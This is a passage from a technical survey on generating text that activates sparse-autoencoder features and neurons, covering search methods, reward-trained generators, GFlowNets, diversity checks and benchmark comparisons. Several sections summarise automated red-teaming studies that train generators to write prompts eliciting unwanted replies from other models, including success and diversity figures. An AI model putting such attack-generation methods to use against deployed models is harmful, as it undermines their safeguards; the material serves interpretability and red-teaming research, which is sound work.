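These searches all look for the most probable texts under the tilted distribution rather than sampling from it, and the most probable text can be very atypical. Suppose one strange text has 100 times the tilted probability of each of a million ordinary activating texts. An exact sampler would return the strange text about once in 10,000 draws, while a perfect optimiser would return it every time.

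EPO's range of fluency weights doesn't make up for this. In the four-text example, the most probable text under the tilted distribution is A when β is below about 0.85 and D when it is above. B and C are never the most probable, even though each has a higher activation than A and a higher prior probability than D. At β = 1 they make up 23% of the tilted distribution. If B and C were groups of texts with different triggers, a search that perfectly maximised EPO's objective at every λ would end with neither trigger. EPO might still find them during the search, so it is worth saving the good texts from every iteration, not just the final eight.

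The number of runs that find a trigger is a poor measure of how common the trigger is, because it depends on the starting texts, on how well the gradient points to the trigger, and on whether a single swap can reach it. For the same reason, these searches don't estimate Z or how often the feature fires.

Wu and Hilton built their sampler by adapting its proposal from GCG, a greedy search, and adding randomness with known probabilities and the Metropolis–Hastings rule. They note that any search of this kind can be used for importance sampling if the program can calculate how likely it was to produce each text. This is difficult for EPO-Assist because its texts depend on a long history of selection and on rewrites by GPT-4o.

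A researcher could also find triggers with ADAPT or EPO, then start a separate Metropolis–Hastings chain from each one. The chains would skip the long search for a first trigger and replace the unusual wording around it with more typical text. At a moderate β, the samples would show how each trigger tends to appear in ordinary sentences. The chains would rarely move from one trigger to another, so comparing how common the triggers are would still require a corpus or plain sampling.

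## Training a generator with the activation as reward

Searches such as EPO and ADAPT start from scratch for every feature and return a handful of texts. The alternative is to train a language model to write text that activates the feature, after which each new text takes only ordinary sampling. Researchers have trained such generators mainly to write prompts that make another model give a chosen response. For features, the evidence consists of one brief report of failure, a method that trains a model to describe features, and experiments that used internal signals as a reward for other purposes.

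### The training loop

The generator q starts as a copy of the prior p. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts.
2. The subject model, whose weights stay fixed, reads each finished text, and the program computes f(x).
3. The program subtracts a penalty if the generator now writes the text more often than the prior does. The reward is r(x) = f(x) − (1/β) log[q(x)/p(x)].
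4. The program adjusts the generator's weights to make texts with above-average rewards more likely.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, carries out step 4 by moving the weights in the direction of

(r(x) − b) · ∇log q(x),

averaged over the batch, where b is the batch's average reward. No gradient has to pass through the subject model, so f can be the SAE's thresholded output. Every score is also a clean re-read, because the subject model reads only finished text.

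The penalty, averaged over the generator's texts, is 1/β times the generator's KL divergence from the prior. The loop therefore maximises the objective J from earlier, and its optimum is the tilted distribution. Texts A to D, with β = 1, show why training stops there. The untrained generator matches the prior, so the penalties are zero, and D has a reward of 8 while A has 0. When the generator matches the tilted distribution, D's reward is 8 − log(0.592/0.001), or 1.6, and A's is 0 − log(0.179/0.9), also 1.6. All four texts then have the same reward, log Z, so none is above average and the weights stop changing.

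Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces step 4 with comparisons. For each pair of texts, the program labels the one with the higher activation the winner, x_w, and the other the loser, x_l. It then raises

log σ((1/β) · [log(q(x_w)/q₀(x_w)) − log(q(x_l)/q₀(x_l))]),

where σ is the logistic function and q₀ is the generator before the update. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a pair with activations of 10 and 9 counts as much as a pair with 10 and 0. In theory it leads to the tilted distribution only if the program picks winners at random, choosing x over x′ with probability σ(f(x) − f(x′)). If the text with the higher activation always wins, each update keeps pushing the two apart, and the length of training matters as well as β.

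### Why training settles on a few triggers

Generators trained this way often end up writing near-copies of one text. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a generator with REINFORCE and a KL penalty. The generator, whose reward was a classifier's score for another model's replies, collapsed to a single prompt.

A sparse feature makes this more likely, because the weights don't change until the feature first fires. If the feature fires in 0.5% of texts, a batch of 64 contains a firing text only 27% of the time, and in the other batches every reward is zero. When one text activates the feature at 10, its reward is nearly 10 above the batch average, and the update makes that text and similar ones more likely. Later batches contain more of these texts, which also get high rewards. The same takeover happens in sequential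 Monte Carlo, but here it changes the generator's weights, so it carries over into every later batch.

Rewarding a feature's value before the SAE applies its threshold gives a signal sooner. But the generator can then raise its average reward by moving all its texts from far below the threshold to just below it, without the feature ever firing.

Sampling from the generator itself causes another problem, because a text's probability rises directly only if the generator writes that text. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues showed the reverse case by training a small model, DistilGPT2, to avoid a list of words in two-token endings to one prompt. The endings were short enough to calculate the exact probability of those words. Standard reinforcement learning cut the probability quickly at first but hardly reduced it further, because the model rarely wrote the words any more. Similarly, a generator that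 has settled on "for example" would rarely write "ejemplo", so training would hardly raise its probability. The penalty does favour texts that the generator has come to write less often than the prior, but only when one of them appears in a batch.

Even with perfect sampling, the objective rewards covering rare triggers very little. J falls short of its maximum by KL(q‖π)/β. Suppose 90% of the tilted distribution π uses one trigger and 10% uses another. A generator q that reproduces the common part exactly and never writes the rare trigger has a divergence of −log 0.9, or about 0.1. At β = 1, finding the second trigger would raise J by only about 0.1, which is 1% of an activation of 10 and could easily be lost in the noise of training. KL(π‖q), which Zhao and colleagues minimised, would be infinite for this generator.

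### One feature or any feature

Training a separate generator for each feature takes a lot of compute. When Lee and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the scored model, training took more than five days with REINFORCE and almost two with their own method. Some of that time went into generating several replies to each prompt. Computing an activation takes only one forward pass, so training on a feature should be faster. Even at one hour each, generators for all 16,384 features of an SAE would take nearly two years of GPU time. Training a generator for a feature makes sense only if the researcher needs thousands of texts that activate it.

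A conditioned generator takes the feature as an input, so one training run can cover the whole dictionary. The developers of the EPO implementation for Gemma 1 2B tried to adapt AdvPrompter, a red-teaming method that alternates between searching for good prompts and fine-tuning a language model to write them. They report that this did not work for arbitrary features. They don't describe the set-up or the results, so it is unclear whether it failed because of the sparse reward, the adaptation or something else.

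SAEExplainer, a model trained by He and colleagues, is the closest thing to a working conditioned generator. It writes descriptions of features, and a separate language model turns each description into the texts that the subject model scores. The explainer is an instruction-tuned version of the subject model, and its prompt contains a placeholder. After the second layer, the program scales the feature's decoder direction to the length of the model's vector at the placeholder's position and adds it to that vector.

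The explainer first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions of 10,000 to 40,000 features. It then wrote six candidate descriptions for each of 5,000 to 10,000 new features. Each candidate's score was the feature's highest activation among four texts written from that description. For DPO, the preferred description was the highest-scoring candidate, and the rejected one was usually the best of those scoring at least 15% lower, so it tended to be plausible but less accurate. The procedure was then repeated with the improved explainer.

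Training with the activation reward produced better descriptions than imitation alone. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the sentences written from the final descriptions reached half the recorded maximum activation, compared with 34% for the Neuronpedia descriptions that the explainer had learned to imitate. Across the six layers tested, the success rate ranged from 27% to 58%, 3 to 9 points above the best descriptions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The explainer was not trained on any of the test features, but they came from the same SAEs as the training features.

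For the 8B and 9B models, the procedure took about ten hours on one GPU, or roughly two seconds for each feature in a 16,384-entry dictionary. A generator that wrote the texts itself could train in the same way, without the intermediate description. It might do better if its input were the feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature fires. But the training would reward only the best text for each feature, so the generator could end up producing only one trigger for each.

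A conditioned generator needs examples to learn from before any reward training. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) trains a generator, called an investigator, that receives a string and writes a prompt that makes Llama 3.1 8B continue with that string. Finding such a prompt is hard, but the model can easily continue a given one, so Li and colleagues had it continue a million passages of web text and trained the investigator to write each passage given its continuation.

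The same reversal would work for features. One scan of a corpus records which features fire on each passage, and the generator learns to write the passage given the feature. Its texts would then activate many features at least occasionally from the start of reward training. But the generator would also learn to write whatever accompanies the trigger in the corpus, and the activation reward would not correct this because those extra traits don't lower the score.

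### Reading the reward from a frozen model

The subject model stays fixed in step 2 of the loop. If the program instead reads activations from the generator as its weights change, training can raise the activation by changing how the model represents the same text. The activation would then disappear when the original model reads the text, as it can with PPLM's edited cache.

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, avoids this by reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, using probes to score its attempts to correct or withdraw doubtful ones. Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. The same budget would have paid for only three to five steps with another language model using web search as the judge.

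On 999 new prompts, the complete system reduced false claims by 58%. About 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserted corrections that kept later sentences from building on an error, and the rest came from correcting the errors themselves. The probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, so the model had not simply learned to evade them. This suggests that a signal inside a model can remain reliable under heavy optimisation, though the aim was accurate text, not text that activates a feature.

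An unreviewed experiment with the open model Qwen3.5-4B came closer to rewarding features directly. One part of the reward was for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The other was the activation of ten SAE features that were more active in correct answers, minus the activation of ten that were more active in wrong ones. Over about 100 steps, the feature part rose from −0.02 to a peak of 0.58. Reinforcement learning can apparently raise the activation of chosen features, but the activations seem to have been measured in the model being trained, so its changed weights may explain some of the rise. Measuring them in a frozen copy would show how much came from different text.

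In a shorter run of the same experiment, the model answered 76% of 100 test questions correctly with the feature reward and 74% without it. It scored 65% when the reward came instead from a single direction in its activations that predicted correctness nearly as well as the feature did. With one run of each and only 100 questions, even the 11-point gap could be chance.

### Penalising text that the generator already writes

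With DPO alone, Li and colleagues' investigator learned to write prompts that asked the model to repeat the target string. This works, but it is only one of many ways to get the string. They therefore trained several investigators in turn and penalised each one for text that the earlier ones already wrote. The reward for prompt x is

r(x) − λ log q̄(x),

where r(x) is the log-probability of the target string after x, and q̄ is a weighted mixture of the earlier investigators. They used λ = 0.5, so a prompt that the earlier investigators write 1,000 times less often than another gains about 3.5 units of reward. This procedure is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimisation, a method that improves a mixture by adding one new component at a time.

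The evaluation used 4,096 strings of ordinary web text. Higher scores mean the prompts made the target string more likely, and higher entropy means the prompts were more varied.

| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| First (DPO alone) | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Second | −1.41 | −1.07 | 2.58 |
| Third | −1.26 | −0.89 | 1.66 |
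| Fourth | −1.02 | −0.60 | 1.09 |
| Mixture of all four | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

DPO raised the average score but cut the entropy by more than half. The second investigator avoided repetition but scored lower than the supervised model. The fourth scored nearly as high as DPO with much more varied prompts. The best prompts from the mixture scored higher than those from any single investigator, presumably because different strings need different strategies.

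A penalty of this kind changes the target distribution. Li and colleagues' objective rewards entropy with a weight of 0.6 and penalises cross-entropy under the prior with a weight of 0.1, so its optimum is proportional to p(x)^(1/6) · exp(r(x)/0.6). If r(x) were the activation, and one of two equally activating texts were a million times rarer under the prior, the generator would write the rarer text only ten times less often. This helps coverage, but the generated texts are not a fair sample.

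The penalty also has to apply to the trigger itself. If the first generator collapses to a few sentences, a new sentence containing "for example" is not penalised. Li and colleagues had a related problem on another task, where their fully trained investigators had such low entropy that penalising their prompts had little effect. They instead based the penalty on a version from early in training, because it followed a similar strategy with more variety.

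Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, built the penalty into a sequence of attempts. Their generator writes a prompt, learns whether it succeeded, and writes another with the earlier ones in view. The reward for each new prompt includes a factor of

1 − (highest similarity to any earlier prompt in the sequence).

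The program multiplies the novelty reward by the success score, so a new prompt that fails receives almost no reward. A classifier judged success from another model's replies. The table shows averages over three training runs. Diversity is the average distance between prompts.

| Training | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting with one example) | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on success alone | 0.02 | 96% |
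| Penalty for similarity to earlier batches | 0.08 | 69% |
| Separate goal and example for each prompt | 0.11 | 89% |
| The same, with a sequence of attempts | 0.15 | 86% |

Training on success alone removed almost all variety. Giving the generator a different goal and example each time, with a reward for staying close to the example, restored some of it, and the sequence of attempts restored more. Results varied a lot between runs, particularly with the penalty for similarity to earlier batches, where the success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues also found that the prompts from that penalty still looked fairly uniform to a human reader, so the scores can overstate how well a method works.

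For a feature, the sequence would start from passages with different apparent triggers, and the generator would see the activation of each earlier text before writing the next. Penalizing similarity between whole texts would work poorly, because the generator could keep the same trigger and change everything around it. Beutel and colleagues saw their generator add arbitrary text to raise its diversity score, and they added a length penalty to discourage this. They also removed the part of each text's embedding that encoded its goal, so that the similarity penalty applied only to style. For a feature, the program could trim each text to the tokens needed to keep most of its activation, then compare the trimmed texts.

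### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) address collapse by changing the training loss. The aim is to write each text with a probability proportional to a reward R(x). With R(x) = p(x) exp(β f(x)), that is the tilted distribution again. The generator trains together with a number Z_θ, an estimate of the normalising constant Z, to minimise

(log Z_θ + log q(x) − log R(x))².

This loss is zero for every text only when Z_θ equals Z and q equals the tilted distribution. It rises when the generator writes a text too often or too rarely, so if the generator overproduces near-copies of one text, training lowers their probability.

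Lee and colleagues point out that GFlowNets for text are equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy. The practical advantage of GFlowNets is that their loss can be computed on any text, including text the generator didn't write. Lee and colleagues trained on a mix of stored texts from earlier in training and new texts, some sampled at a higher temperature for variety. For a feature, the stored texts could also include top-activating corpus passages or texts found by EPO.

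Training on texts that activate the feature could help when the generator's own samples never do. Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000 with an activation of 10, and β is 1. If the program trains only on texts where the feature doesn't fire, the loss is already zero with Z_θ = 1 and q = p, so the generator learns nothing. A single passage where the feature fires has a loss of (0 − 10)², or 100. Training on that passage shouldn't make the generator produce it all the time, because the tilted distribution makes each firing text only about 200 times more likely than the prior does. For any particular 50-token passage, that is still a tiny probability.

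*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) introduced GFlowNet training for language models. When filling in a missing sentence of a story, the trained model tended to write sentences that made more sense than ordinary samples and were more varied than those from a beam search designed for diversity.

GFlowNets can collapse too. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that plain GFlowNet training led to increasingly similar prompts, partly because the reward arrived only at the end of each text. Activation scores have the same drawback. Lee and colleagues found that their GFlowNet wrote varied and successful prompts when success was common, but its success rate dropped sharply when success was rare. With Gemma 2B as the scored model, only 12% of its prompts succeeded. The method was also sensitive to the strength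 of the reward, and changing that setting greatly reduced either the diversity of the prompts or their success rate.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute much of the instability to estimating Z. They remove Z by comparing texts in pairs. At the optimum, log q(x) − log R(x) is the same for every text, so they train the difference between two texts toward zero. They also mask noisy rewards and add a term that keeps the generator from getting stuck on gibberish. Noise should matter less when the reward is a feature's activation, because the same text always produces the same activation. Removing Z could matter more, because the estimate of Z for a rare feature depends on the few texts that activate it.

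Lee and colleagues' own fix was simpler. They kept every prompt from GFlowNet training that passed thresholds for success and fluency, then fine-tuned the generator as it was before GFlowNet training to imitate those prompts, all weighted equally. This took two hours and raised the success rate on Gemma 2B from 12% to 85%, while the prompts stayed varied. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,003 prompts that came from existing collections and hadn't been tested on Gemma 2B reached only 4%. Testing each text on the subject model therefore seems to matter more than having a large collection.

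This second stage doesn't depend on how the texts were found. A researcher could collect activating texts from a corpus, prompted sampling and several ADAPT runs, keep those that pass a clean re-read, and fine-tune a language model on them without reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model would cover the triggers in the collection, in the proportions in which the searches found them. It could combine a known trigger with new contexts, but it would be unlikely to find a trigger that the collection lacked.

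## Checking the output for fluency, diversity and collapse

Every method so far gives the researcher a set of texts and a clean activation score for each. The researcher cannot tell from the scores whether the texts resemble real language, how many different triggers they contain, or whether the method missed any triggers.

### Calibrating cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has no fixed threshold for fluency, so it has to be compared with a reference. Text from the Pile has an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat texts below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as ordinary. These figures apply only to 12-token texts scored by Pythia-12B. Longer texts usually have a lower average because the first tokens, which have little context, are the hardest to predict. A researcher who generates 36-token texts with Gemma as the prior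 should compute the reference from 36-token corpus slices scored by Gemma.

Graham and colleagues accept texts that score between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing, and report the strongest activation within it. The upper limit is very loose, at almost five standard deviations above the Pile average. The lower limit would exclude about a quarter of ordinary 12-token slices if the Pile values followed a normal distribution. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different models and text lengths.

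Graham and colleagues also checked cross-entropy against human judgement. Five annotators rated the fluency of 80 sentences from 0 to 5, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. The sentences came from a task in which each method rewrote one line of a story to change the model's next word, so the check did not involve SAE features. The sample mixed GPT-4o's sentences with those from token-swapping searches, and a large gap in fluency between the two groups would raise the correlation even if cross-entropy ranked sentences less well within each group.

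Very low values often mean that the text repeats itself. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In the first repeat, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than in the original sentence. The average probability rose with each copy until it levelled off. Even sentences of random tokens showed this rise, though ordinary sentences reached a high probability sooner. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows the same rapid rise for one repeated sentence.

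Repetition can make gibberish look fluent. Suppose a 36-token text consists of nine nonsense tokens written four times, and the copies have average cross-entropies of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5. The average for the whole text is 3.6, slightly lower than for a typical slice of the Pile. A second measure, such as the share of distinct words, detects this repetition.

### The dispute over fluency

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use, reveal more about the underlying mechanism and represent patterns that generalise better. They present these claims as premises and do not test them.

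Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty makes texts easier to interpret. They used 60 SAE features, 50 of them from a set weighted towards difficult features, and compared plain GCG, GCG with a penalty of λ = 1.0, and ADAPT. Three raters, including one of the researchers, saw a description of each feature, its top corpus passages and one text from each method in random order. The raters scored each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the passages).

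The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Activation mattered more. For plain GCG, activation had a correlation of 0.645 with the rating, and texts whose activation exceeded the dataset maximum were overwhelmingly interpretable. ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than those of both GCG versions. In a separate test on the 50 difficult features, stronger fluency penalties lowered the activations that GCG reached.

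These results do not rule out a benefit from fluency. The raters already had a description of the feature, so they only had to recognise a pattern, which is easier than discovering one in a string of fragments. The difficult features came from the last three layers of Gemma 2 2B, where activations tend to be largest, so a fluency penalty of 1.0 may have changed the texts very little. ADAPT's fluency penalty rises to 3.0, but ADAPT differs from GCG in too many other ways to tell whether the penalty helped.

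Whether fluency matters probably depends on the aim. A researcher looking for a trigger word can often find it in gibberish, but one studying what a feature does in ordinary language needs fluent text.

### Counting triggers

Different sentences can share a trigger, so to measure diversity a program first has to find the part of each text that the activation depends on. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, do this for a neuron's top corpus passages in three steps:

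1. Trim the passage to the shortest run of tokens that ends on the most active one and keeps half of that token's activation.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token and compute its importance, 1 − (activation after replacement) / (activation before). A value near 1 means that the neuron needs this token.
3. Replace each important token with words that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, considers likely in that position. Keep the variants that retain more than half of the activation.

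The formula printed in *Neuron to Graph* has the ratio upside down, which contradicts its description. Foote and colleagues processed all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one GPU, under ten seconds each. They tested the procedure only on corpus passages, but it should work the same way on generated text.

Thompson and colleagues test how exact a trigger is by trying 32 replacements for the token at each position and recording the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop removes most of the activation, the neuron needs that exact token. If only the largest drop does, other tokens would also work there.

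The program can then group texts by trigger. Cardoso and colleagues measure a feature's diversity as the number of distinct peak tokens, ignoring capital letters, divided by the number of passages. If ten generated texts peak on "example" six times, "Example" once, "eg" twice and "ejemplo" once, the ratio is 3/10. This ratio counts "ejemplo" as much as "example", even though "example" is far more common. The exponential of the entropy of the shares (70%, 20% and 10%) takes frequency into account and gives an effective number of 2.2 equally common triggers. Both measures use only the peak token, so they miss differences between triggers that lie only in the preceding words.

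For features that respond to topics or contexts, a program can compare embeddings instead. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) embeds about 1,000 strongly activating corpus excerpts per neuron with a sentence encoder, groups the embeddings into five clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster. A low average similarity between the descriptions suggests that the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled as possibly having a single concept, the clusters included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

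This method always produces five clusters, even for a feature with one trigger, so each description needs its own test. For GPT-2 XL neurons, PRISM compared texts written from each description with control texts. The best of each neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, but the average over all five was only 0.65, so some clusters may describe little that activates the neuron. For generated texts, embedding only the trimmed trigger and its context is also safer, because otherwise different sentences around the same trigger would count as diversity.

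A single EPO run can fail to find any fluent text that activates the chosen neuron. Across 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among fluent texts, those with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

We can also use the runs to estimate the chance that another run will produce a new trigger. If we take the strongest trigger from each of 60 runs and three triggers appear only once, that chance is about 3/60, or 5%. This Good–Turing estimate assumes that the runs are independent and covers only triggers that the method can reach.

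Two triggers may also activate a feature through the same internal mechanism. Thompson and colleagues want a method for finding texts that activate a feature through different circuits in the earlier layers. Counting words or comparing embeddings cannot measure that kind of diversity.

### Forms of collapse

In the simplest form of collapse, the outputs are near copies of each other. One EPO run on a layer 17 neuron in Pythia-12B gave 12 texts with different balances of activation and fluency. Eight contained "hit on TV, streaming online" and differed mainly in their opening words, such as "Books", "Theatre" and "Museum". Resampling in sequential Monte Carlo similarly produces copies that share the same opening.

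Another form of collapse is a single repeated word. In the EPO runs on Gemma 1 2B, some of the strongest texts for a feature that fires on "quite" were hard to read and just repeated the word many times. But repetition can also be the trigger, as with another feature in the same SAE that fires when a token appears several times in a row. Deleting all but one copy should distinguish the two cases, because "quite" alone should still activate the first feature, while a single token should not activate the second.

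A search can also put several triggers in one text. For the "example" neuron, EPO found combinations such as "i.e. for example". Such a text may activate the neuron strongly, but the triggers can be mistaken for parts of one phrase. Deleting them one at a time shows whether each is enough by itself to activate the neuron.

Finally, a token may raise the score for reasons unrelated to what normally activates the feature. One of the strongest texts for the repeated-token feature contained the non-repeating fragment "shenan". The researchers suspect that the search chose it because the feature's direction strongly promotes that token as the model's next word. A clean re-read through the complete SAE would show whether the feature fired at all, and deleting "shenan" would show whether the fragment mattered.

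### The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B

This neuron, which Thompson and colleagues call L10.N5, shows how these checks work together. They list 14 texts from the 60 EPO runs, each with an activation above 5. The table shows how ten of them end.

| End of the text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "ex. if" | 3.49 | 6.29 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
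| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "(so if" | 4.95 | 6.52 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "(so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| "(* ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |

Half of the 14 texts have a cross-entropy below 6, and 13 fall within Graham and colleagues' window of 3 to 9. The only text outside the window contains "ejemplo", the one trigger that isn't in English. Filtering for fluency first would therefore hide evidence that the neuron responds to more than English. It is better to collect the triggers first and then test each one in a fluent sentence (a Spanish one for "ejemplo").

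The neuron may respond generally to phrases that introduce a specific case. The two strongest texts both end in "example", but "(so if" reaches 6.52 without that word. Someone who saw only the top two texts might conclude that the neuron detects the word "example".

Thompson and colleagues conclude that combining several example-related phrases raises the activation. The listed texts aren't enough to show this, because "(ie example, if" has a lower activation than "so for example" at a similar cross-entropy. The words before these endings also differ, so a fair test would keep the rest of the text fixed and remove one phrase at a time. Thompson and colleagues chose the texts to illustrate different kinds of response, so the number listed for each trigger is weak evidence of how common that trigger is.

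### Telling collapse from a single trigger

If every text ends in "example", more texts from the same run cannot show whether the method collapsed or the neuron has only one trigger.

The most direct test for collapse is to forbid the trigger and run the method again. If the new texts reach a similar activation with another trigger, the first set had collapsed. If the best activation falls close to zero, it is more likely that the neuron or feature has only one trigger, but a few failed runs are weak evidence. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a second trigger, ten runs all miss it 35% of the time, and 30 runs all miss it 4% of the time.

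Other checks can find triggers that the generation method misses. A researcher can replace the trigger it found with related words and translations, and check corpus passages with moderate activations as well as the top ones. It also helps to run the same method on a feature known to have several triggers. If the method finds only one of them, its failure to find a second trigger for the new feature is weak evidence that none exists.

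### Why the strongest texts can mislead

Finding different kinds of text that activate a neuron does not fully show that it is polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that has large activations for at least two distinct concepts, and whose activations, when changed, affect the model's behaviour related to both. Generated texts can provide evidence of the large activations, but testing the effect on behaviour requires intervening in the model.

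Even for the first part, the strongest texts can be misleading. They would leave out the unrelated triggers that the "example" neuron responds to below an activation of about 5. For neuron 1000 in layer 3 of the same model, even the strongest texts are a mix of words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these had in common.

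Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. They passed labelled texts, such as news stories sorted by subject, through several models. For each concept, they took the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts about that concept, and τ sets the width of the range. In Llama 3.2 3B, one neuron's average activation on business news corresponded to stories about brokerages and company earnings. Near the upper end of the business range, the stories shifted towards technology, such as demand for database software. The strongest texts would therefore give a misleading impression of what the neuron mostly does with business news.

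Suppressing a neuron only within the range for one concept did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than suppressing it entirely. But the ranges overlapped more in early layers and for neurons less closely tied to the concepts. The evidence comes from ordinary neurons and broad labels such as "business". SAE features are zero on most tokens, so their activations may not form ranges like these.

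### Remedies

Banning known triggers works with any of the methods. When Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that made "dog" the most likely next word, they rejected any text containing "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated it. The strongest texts then began with "canine". This experiment targeted the model's output, but the same ban should work for a feature.

Graham and colleagues propose a similar filter for their story task, in which EPO inserted the target word in 8 of the 20 stories they inspected. For a feature, the filter should ban strings of letters regardless of capitalization, because banning a single token would still allow the same word split into different tokens. Misspellings such as "Exsample" would still pass the filter, so the researcher has to add variants as they appear.

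Banning a trigger leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining texts unchanged, so a method that samples fairly from the tilted distribution will still sample fairly from the texts without that trigger. An optimiser will only find the next strongest trigger it can reach.

Running separate groups, as ADAPT does, can keep one strong trigger from displacing the others. ADAPT also lets the user merge the groups after a set number of iterations, but keeping them separate is better for coverage. Once one group finds a trigger, a shared ban list would block it in the others, so that no two groups find the same one. Novelty rewards serve a similar purpose for trained generators.

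To study weaker responses, a researcher can target a band of activations instead of the maximum. One way is to replace the activation score with

−(f(x) − c)² / (2s²),

where c is the centre of the band and s controls its width. For the "example" neuron, c = 3 and s = 0.5 would give a score of 0 to a text with an activation of 3, −2 to one with an activation of 4, and −98 to one with an activation of 10. With β = 1, the tilted distribution would then almost never include the strongest "example" texts, so the unrelated triggers would have room to appear.

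The researcher can choose the bands from the distribution of activations in a corpus. PRISM similarly selects excerpts evenly from the top 1% of activations, which covers a wider range than taking only the strongest. A middle band may still include weak versions of the main trigger, such as misspellings, so the texts need trimming and grouping as before. Sampling suits this target better than optimisation, because many texts can fall within the band and an optimiser would favour the most predictable of them.

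## Choosing a method: head-to-head results and compute cost

Two studies ran several of these methods (token-swapping searches, beam search and prompting) on the same SAE features. No comparable test on features appears to exist for PPLM, FUDGE, sequential Monte Carlo or MCMC, so they have to be judged by results from other tasks and estimates of the compute they would need.

### ContextBench: the strongest fluent text

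The ContextBench set has 205 features, but its published win rates cover only the 102 from Gemma 2 2B, all in layer 15 or above. Graham and colleagues ran each search three times per feature, for 150 iterations on 36-token texts, starting from random web text. GPT-4o wrote new texts from the feature's Neuronpedia description and top corpus passages. For each pair of methods, the researchers compared the highest activation each reached on texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table gives the share of features on which the row's method won.

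| Method | Against EPO | Against GCG | Against GPT-4o | Against top corpus passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 92.4% | 97.3% | about 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 6.3% | – | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 17.9% | – | 17.3% |

The three versions of EPO perform similarly. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%), and its 56% win rate over EPO-Assist could easily be due to chance.

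More than half of GPT-4o's texts, including some of its best, fell outside the fluency limits, presumably because its prose was often too predictable. For 27 of the 102 features, it had no text within the limits. Its average activation was 0.68 times the dataset maximum over all its texts, but 0.45 times over those within the limits. This is roughly in line with the results of He and colleagues, in which about half of the sentences written from a good description reached half the recorded maximum. Prompting tends to produce text that activates a feature moderately, so it does poorly when methods are compared by their strongest text.

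Searching for activating text can also correct a wrong description of a feature. The top corpus passages for one feature suggested that it fires on recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another feature fires mostly on the number "1", but its Neuronpedia description misled GPT-4o. The EPO methods found texts that activated it strongly. The advantage of EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting grew most with the breadth of a feature's vocabulary, while the corpus passages and GPT-4o's texts improved little.

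The ranking reversed when the task was to rewrite one sentence of a story so that a given word became the likely continuation. GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. GPT-4o had the target word and could reason about what would lead to it. The task did not test feature activation, but the result suggests that prompting is hard to beat when a researcher already knows what the trigger is.

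### ADAPT: the strongest text of any kind

Cardoso and colleagues used 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between 3 and 25. They compared raw activations on the last token of texts about ten tokens long and set no limit on cross-entropy.

| Pair of methods | Features on which the first reached a higher activation |
|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% |
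| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% |

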